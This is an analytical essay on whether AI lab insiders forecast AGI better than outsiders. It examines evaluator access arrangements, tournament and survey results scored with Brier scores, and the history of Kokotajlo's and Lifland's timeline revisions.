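If insiders predict early dates because of private evidence, outsiders who see that evidence should move towards the insiders' view. Two arrangements in autumn 2026 came close to testing this. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also lists requirements for evaluators, including expertise in frontier models and holding no shares in the company.

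In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. In early December the agreements were only about three weeks old, which was too soon to compare forecasts from before and after they began.

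METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are more useful, although most of them came before the October arrangement and on narrower terms. Its team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received the models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. No published AGI forecast shows whether the experience changed anyone's views. None of the publications METR lists up to 5 November 2026, which include risk reviews, security tests and testimony to the US Senate, gives a revised date for AGI. The companies had asked for risk assessments, and nobody published the team's forecasts from before they started.

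METR's view of AI's effect on research provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In May, METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly. In November, after seeing much more data, METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed. This estimate is well below what the Slack polls would suggest but above the company's public statement in August. METR evidently did not adopt the staff's impressions in full. But AI models had also improved between May and November, so access alone may not explain its conclusion.

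Readers cannot check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's expert judgment, which is stronger evidence than a lab's own word but weaker than the data.

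The larger problem is that the labs did not choose their visitors at random. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. The AI Futures Project, which has published some of the earliest AGI dates, is one floor above METR's office, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for financial auditors.

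These ties could hide the effect of private evidence on forecasts, or produce a change that looks like one. Evaluators who already expect AGI soon, and have heard hints from friends at the labs, may learn little from official access, so their forecasts could stay the same even if the evidence would greatly surprise an outsider. If their forecasts did move earlier, the cause could be eleven weeks of socializing with people who expect AGI soon. An economist who expects AGI in 2060 would be a better test of the evidence's effect, but might not know how to interpret a training run, and the labs want evaluators who do.

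### People who join and people who leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company and stayed, replied that Coxon was correct. Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, or the fear as marketing. It does not show how likely they think the outcome is, since "could" is compatible with a 5% chance, or where the fear came from, since the two men had shared both a workplace and access to its private results.

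One of the Anthropic researchers who spoke out that week said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Senior employees tend to have wider access to information and to have spent longer among their colleagues, so this pattern does little to show whether their concern comes from insider knowledge or shared belief. The company may also promote the people who take its mission most seriously.

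When researchers leave a lab, their private knowledge goes out of date. If most results become public within seven months, someone who left two years ago should have little advantage over a well-read outsider, apart from skill and friends at the lab who still share information. Those who keep predicting the same early date for AGI years after leaving must therefore be relying mainly on public evidence or on conviction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has since changed his predicted date several times, so he did not simply keep the view he left with. Leaving Meta made no visible difference to Yann LeCun's doubts about language models.

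Paul Christiano is the clearest case of someone whose forecasts moved earlier around the time he gained access to a lab. In October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, to AI powerful enough to build a structure around the Sun that captures its energy. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, he gave a conditional estimate of one in three for superintelligence within a year. The change is too large to credit to his new position or to explain entirely by the difference in targets. In the three years between the two forecasts, people outside the labs could also see AI go from struggling with school mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

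## How insiders' and outsiders' forecasts have scored

Many short-term forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates. If insiders know more than other people, their forecasts should have been more accurate. The two groups are hard to compare because lab leaders rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, and most of their staff never publish predictions.

The usual measure of a probability's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

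(forecast − outcome)²

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, the first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.36. An answer of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by giving that answer every time.

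Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely can expect to score 0.24 by saying so, but 0.33 if she exaggerates to 90% (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81). Chief executives who say that AGI is "probably" a few years away face no such penalty, because nobody can calculate a Brier score without a number.

### The 2022 tournament

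One large set of scored forecasts comes from a tournament held in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict threats to humanity and to try to persuade one another. In September 2025, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gave results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Brier scores treat each group's probability as one forecast of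 a yes-or-no event.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse than both experts and superforecasters.

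The experts' forecasts on climate technology may explain why their lead on AI did not make them more accurate overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. If specialists generally overestimate progress in new technology, the experts' better scores on AI are only weak evidence that they understood it better.

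Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat the extended trend either. A lab researcher's correct prediction of next year's test scores therefore shows private knowledge only if extending the trend in past scores would have been less accurate.

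### Forecasts for 2025

A survey of forecasts for 2025 comes closer to testing people who expect AGI soon. The AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

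| Measure | When surveyed | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
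| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were mostly close on the five tests, though they were 20 points too low on cybersecurity and slightly too high on software. The forecasters were much further off on revenue, predicting only about half of the actual figure even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone. Public concern grew far less than they expected.

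The survey's forecasters had mixed results when predicting whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how much its models could help with various kinds of harm. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice much help with a weapon. All three ratings rose, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to everything.

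The AI Digest did not choose its forecasters for their access to unreleased models, and most had probably seen only public results, though some may have worked at labs. The group still predicted two of the five scores almost exactly, about a year ahead. The same predictions from a lab employee would therefore have been little evidence of private knowledge.

Epoch AI also divided the forecasters by timeline. People who expected machines to do every task by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who gave later dates. AI improved quickly that year, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. The comparison covers only one year, and even the forecasters who gave later dates were unusually optimistic, so it cannot show how either group would have compared with typical professors.

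### Forecasts about mathematics

LEAP's experts made their first predictions in mid-2025, and AI results in mathematics have already exceeded many of them. FrontierMath contains hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The forecasts below are from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The typical expert saw a 25% chance that the score would be higher than the figure in the third column.

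| End of | Median expert | Typical expert's 25% chance of more than | Median member of the public | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 41% | 27% | about 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 93% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The result for 2025 fell just inside the typical expert's range. By September 2026 the score was above the range for 2030, more than four years early. Superforecasters had made predictions similar to the experts'. The panel's experts were also further off for the end of 2025 than the AI Digest's forecasters, who had predicted 40% several months earlier. Some of the difference may be because the panel's organisers had told experts that the best score so far was 19%, while later respondents to the AI Digest saw a figure of 24%. But the AI Digest's forecasters, who were younger and less eminent and mostly expected AGI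 soon, made the better forecast without any obvious advantage in access.

The panel's second survey, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, with the company's internal Claude models. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

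| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 0.16 |

The 60% forecast for 2040 was reasonable, since the median expert thought the event more likely than not, but the experts misjudged how soon it would happen. All three scores come from a single proof, so they count as only one surprise.

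Some panelists may have given low probabilities for 2027 for a reason unrelated to AI. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, and several panelists argued that this nearly ruled out the early dates. If the question had required an award, the 10% forecast for 2027 would score 0.01 instead of 0.81. But the question asked about solving a problem, so 0.81 is the more natural score.

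The four groups of experts, the superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. The 57 industry staff therefore did no better than the economists or, on this question, people with no special knowledge. But few of those 57 worked at frontier labs, so their median is weak evidence about insiders. The most confident tenth of experts gave at least 65% for 2030, which scores 0.12 or less. Checking how many of them worked at frontier labs would be more informative than comparing the medians.

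High forecasters on the panel often cited an insider. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, and expected this to take a year to a year and a half. It later emerged that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI, a rival, published a solution about 20 months after he spoke, and mathematicians were soon arguing over it, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems. Hassabis was slightly early and wrong about which lab would publish first, but his forecast was a much better guide than the president's. He made it in public, so outsiders could use it too.

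Other outsiders with deep knowledge of mathematics or AI were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet in 2025 that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Expertise in a subject evidently did not help people predict how soon AI would master it.

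### Company leaders' predictions

The broadest comparison of insiders' forecasts with everyone else's is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which looked back over 18 months of forecasts. Its author, the writer Benjamin Todd, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, but only slightly. According to Todd, a reader who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

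His examples of underestimates extend beyond mathematics. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached it that spring. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that many readers considered extreme, put the largest AI company's yearly revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

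Todd includes his own errors. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, higher than most forecasts but still years too late. His forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and as of October he thought that forecast had been right.

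AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent people's predictions much more harshly. Of the five it considered settled by September 2026, it counted only one as a hit, the forecast of Olympiad gold. The four misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

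The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. The Ledger grades each prediction as a hit or a miss at its deadline, so an event that happens a few months late counts the same as one that never happens. It also collects "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than the average insider's. Todd gives credit for near misses, but he chose which forecasts to compare and doesn't score leaders, experts and superforecasters on a common scale.

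The score for Dario Amodei's best-known short-term forecast depends heavily on how it is graded. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. One LEAP expert took this to mean 90% of coding in the United States and called it "a fantastic dud". The Ledger also marks it as missed. A more generous test counts only the code at Amodei's own company, Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at 80%, and it later reported over 90% for September 2026. By that measure, his forecast came true after 18 months instead of six, at the outer limit of Todd's rule.

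Anthropic is the most favourable case for the forecast because its engineers build the tool and have every reason to use it, so its figure cannot show that AI writes 90% of code at banks or hospitals. Nor does writing most of the code amount to doing most of the work, since engineers still decide what to build, and they review the result. Amodei presumably knew more than any outsider about how his engineers worked, but his forecast was about a year early even for them.

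A sceptic's score also depends on the deadline. Suppose that in March 2025 an optimist gave Claude an 80% chance of writing 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2025 and a 95% chance by September 2026, while a sceptic gave 5% and 20%. The optimist scores 0.64 on the early deadline and 0.0025 on the late one, and the sceptic's scores are the reverse. Their averages are the same, but each could claim to have forecast better by citing only one deadline.

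Insiders' forecasts have sometimes been wrong by decades. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, who had just helped build a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both men knew the best systems of their time as well as anyone, and early success seems to have misled them. Their errors are a reason to be cautious about insiders' judgement, but people remember these predictions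 partly because they failed, and neither man had decades of measurements to extrapolate from.

### Separating optimism from skill

Company leaders' recent forecasting record would look good even if they had no insider knowledge. When progress is fast, a person who always says "soon" will beat a careful forecaster who allows for a possible slowdown.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that AI will reach each of ten milestones within two years. Five milestones are easy and five are hard, and fast and slow progress are equally likely. AI reaches all ten if progress is fast, but only three of the easy ones if it is slow. A careful forecaster therefore gives each easy milestone an 80% chance and each hard one a 50% chance. An enthusiast gives every milestone a 90% chance, and a doubter gives every milestone a 10% chance. The table shows their average Brier scores.

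| Forecaster | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast (always 90%) | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Careful forecaster (80% or 50%) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Doubter (always 10%) | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The careful forecaster has the best average score, but the enthusiast scores better when progress is fast, and the doubter scores slightly better when it is slow. Someone who looked only at the fast period would conclude that the enthusiast understood AI best. Progress has been fast since early 2025, and the forecasters who have done well since then would have done badly if models had stopped improving.

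Adding more questions from the same period provides little extra information, because their outcomes are often correlated. By the same formula used for correlated experts, 20 questions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent questions (20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9). FrontierMath scores, time horizons and lab revenue, for example, probably all rose in part because the same models improved.

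People also tend to remember the forecasters who turned out to be right. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Dozens of executives make bold claims every year. Some are wrong, as Musk was about 2025, but somebody was likely to be right about mathematics. A fair test would choose the forecasters before anyone knew the results.

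Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* comes closer to such a test, because it revisits an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021. He had not yet worked at OpenAI, so the company's private results cannot explain whatever he got right. But he evaluates the essay himself, and because it is a story about the future, he has a lot of freedom in deciding which parts count as correct.

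Correctly forecasting where progress will be fastest is better evidence of knowledge than correctly forecasting fast progress overall. Suppose four test scores rise by 50, 40, 30 and 20 points. A professor who predicted a rise of 35 on every test got the average right. A lab researcher who predicted 30, 20, 10 and 0 was 20 points too low each time, twice the professor's average error. But she correctly predicted every difference between the tests, which she could not have done through general optimism or pessimism. If lab staff regularly did this on tests that their companies had not yet reported, private information would be the natural explanation.

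Todd attributes his mistakes to uncertainty about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Outsiders could not tell in early 2025, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Researchers who had watched the next models train may have known that the faster trend was continuing, in which case the leaders' better record would reflect knowledge and not just habitual optimism. But someone who merely assumed that the newest trend would hold would have made the same forecasts, and no large group of lab staff published probabilities at the time that could distinguish the two explanations.

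### From test scores to AGI

A forecaster who has proven good at predicting test scores could still be wrong about AGI. People who disagree about AGI often expect similar test scores. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031 at the time, while Erdil has argued that it will take several decades. One crucial disagreement between them is how much the tests reveal about progress towards AGI, so a high score that both expected cannot show which is right.

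The same holds for the FrontierMath result. Suppose people who expect AGI by 2030 gave a 60% chance of a score above 90% by the end of 2026, and people who expect it after 2045 gave 40%. The result multiplies the odds in favour of the first group's view by 1.5. An outsider who had considered the two views equally likely should now give the first view a 60% probability. If both groups had given the result the same chance, the outsider's estimate should stay the same, however impressive the result was.

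Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can often check the answers. Panelists who made high forecasts pointed to this in 2025, and events have supported them. The Riemann proof therefore implies much less about jobs such as therapy or management, which the LEAP definition of AGI also covers.

Tests of AI research have a similar weakness. Epoch AI notes that the machine learning problems in the 2025 survey have quick feedback and few things happening at once, while real research may involve millions of lines of code. Developers also work directly on raising scores on popular tests, so a forecaster can predict a score correctly by guessing what the labs will concentrate on.

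Revenue partly addresses these doubts, since customers pay for usefulness, not test scores. The combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even forecasters with short timelines expected. Yet revenue can grow quickly while AI does only a small part of the economy's work. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, but assisting with that share of tasks is far from being able to outperform professionals in every office job.

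For participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy on the 38 scored short-term questions with estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. This result concerns catastrophe rather than the date of AGI, but it suggests that an outsider cannot simply find the best short-term forecasters and adopt their view of the long term.

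Under Todd's rule, leaders' predictions come true in one to three times the stated time. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, so the rule would put its arrival between late 2028 and late 2035, well before the LEAP median of 2050. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, when developers already know roughly what they will build. Leaders may be much further off about problems that nobody has solved, as Simon was with his twenty-year forecast, which is still unfulfilled after more than sixty years.

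One question in the 2022 tournament will eventually test forecasts of AGI itself, because it is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters will score 0.98 and experts 0.83, both very poor, and if he doesn't, both groups will score almost zero. Either way it will be a single result, and it may come only after the dates Hassabis gave.

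## How forecasts have been revised

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. Until then, outsiders can learn something from how forecasters revise their dates, because people who respond to evidence should revise differently from people who follow their colleagues.

A rational forecaster cannot expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. If she gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance today and is sure that she will say 40% next year, she has reason to say 40% now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that her earlier forecasts ignored evidence she could have used, although luck can also produce such a run. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has up to a one-in-eight chance (10 ÷ 80) of reaching 80%, however many steps the rise takes.

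### A test that needs no outcome

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned a related idea into a statistical test. They measure how much a person changes her mind by squaring each change in her probability p and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked:

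average sum of (change in p)² = average fall in p(1 − p)

People who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up more certain. The paper illustrates this with two coin tosses. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average of the two is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

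Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 20% to 50%, then to 30%, then to 60%. Her movement is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22, and her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24. She has changed her mind a great deal and become less certain, which suggests that she overreacts to news.

A single path is weak evidence, however, because the equation holds only on average. If evidence arrived in pieces of the right size, a rational forecaster would follow this path one time in seven (20/50 × 50/70 × 30/60). For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can reject rationality from a single path only if movement exceeds 2.69, which would take eleven swings between 25% and 75%. They also show that no single path of very small changes can prove that a forecaster is too stubborn.

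The test is more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after a routine model launch and too little after a major result.

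AGI forecasts are harder to test because most of them are single dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of changing estimates could be rational if the forecaster was uncertain enough at the start. Someone who moves her forecast from 2030 to 2050 and back may be rational if she thinks AGI could take centuries. Forecasts can also move later just because time passes. If a forecaster always gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the coming year, her median date will always be about 14 years away, so it will slip by a year for every year without AGI. Steady movement towards earlier dates is harder to explain this way.

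### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Most groups have moved their forecasts earlier. The median date AI Impacts' respondents gave for machines able to do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, notes that most of the respondents' dates for narrower tasks also moved earlier. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027. In 2023 they changed that to 2025, though AI could arguably already write such programs at the time of the survey.

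OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which gave the researchers a good public reason to revise their forecasts. But a 13-year revision is large for one year's news, and suggests that many had paid little attention to earlier language models. This is a reason to trust the forecasts of insiders, who had taken those models more seriously. But the two surveys did not follow the same individuals, so some of the change could come from differences in who answered.

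The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has moved much further. In 2020 it put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029, though both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier. The Metaculus definition of AGI includes robotic abilities but not the ability to carry out long projects, so AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI, and newcomers can shift a median even if nobody changes their mind.

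LEAP avoids that problem by questioning the same people again. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. It paired the two sets of answers from 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and also reported the public's answers.

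| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individually, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Among 264 people, that is about 40 large increases and 29 large decreases, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the group had simply been adopting a fashionable view, there would probably have been fewer large decreases.

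Superforecasters revised their answers about AI's importance by about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. They may have been catching up with evidence that experts already understood. They may also have deferred to the experts, whose first answers the institute had published in the meantime. The question was not about the date of AGI, so the answers don't show how far anyone's timeline moved.

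### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have published unusually detailed histories of their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates they gave for AGI up to January 2026. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table is approximate, because in April 2026 the group reported only that these medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

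| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence from about 2070 to 2029 before he joined OpenAI in 2022. By that December his median was 2027. Access to a frontier lab can therefore explain at most two years of the roughly 43-year change, and even those two may have another cause, because ChatGPT came out in the same period.

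Lifland attributes his shorter timelines more to evidence than to the people around him, though he has forgotten exactly why he made his largest revision. In 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those with short timelines. By April 2025 his median forecast had moved 29 years earlier. He attributes the first ten years of that change to AI's unexpectedly high scores on MATH and MMLU. He thinks he moved the next 12 probably because progress, including GPT-4, was faster than he had expected. The next three came at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". The last four followed results from the group's forecasting model and better AI scores than he had expected on a test of AI research.

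Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025. In February Kokotajlo went from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him that AI with high test scores would still have important gaps in its abilities. He added that a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had probably made him receptive to the argument. In August he moved to the end of 2029 and cited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI had improved somewhat faster than its historical rate that year, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after the group corrected errors in its model, and then to 2035 when a new model gave later dates.

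Several newspapers overstated these delays by comparing the 2027 date in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) with the group's newer medians. The group had set the scenario in the year they considered most likely, but each author's original median was later. By that comparison, Lifland's forecast slipped by eight years, although his median moved by about three and a half.

### Earlier again in 2026

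The group's 2026 updates mostly concern two earlier milestones. The first is an automated coder, a system so valuable that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, a system that would be more useful to a company on its own than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Newly tested models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, so both men shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo also cut the length of the tasks that an automated coder must be able to complete from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6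 had impressed him. The group gave a little weight to lab researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner, but noted that many other researchers disagreed.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. One of their new methods extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

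Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would have given Kokotajlo a forecast of November 2027. He used five months instead, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. In this calculation, social influence made his date about six months later.

The largest revision came in November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for this forecast and for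 their 35–65% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

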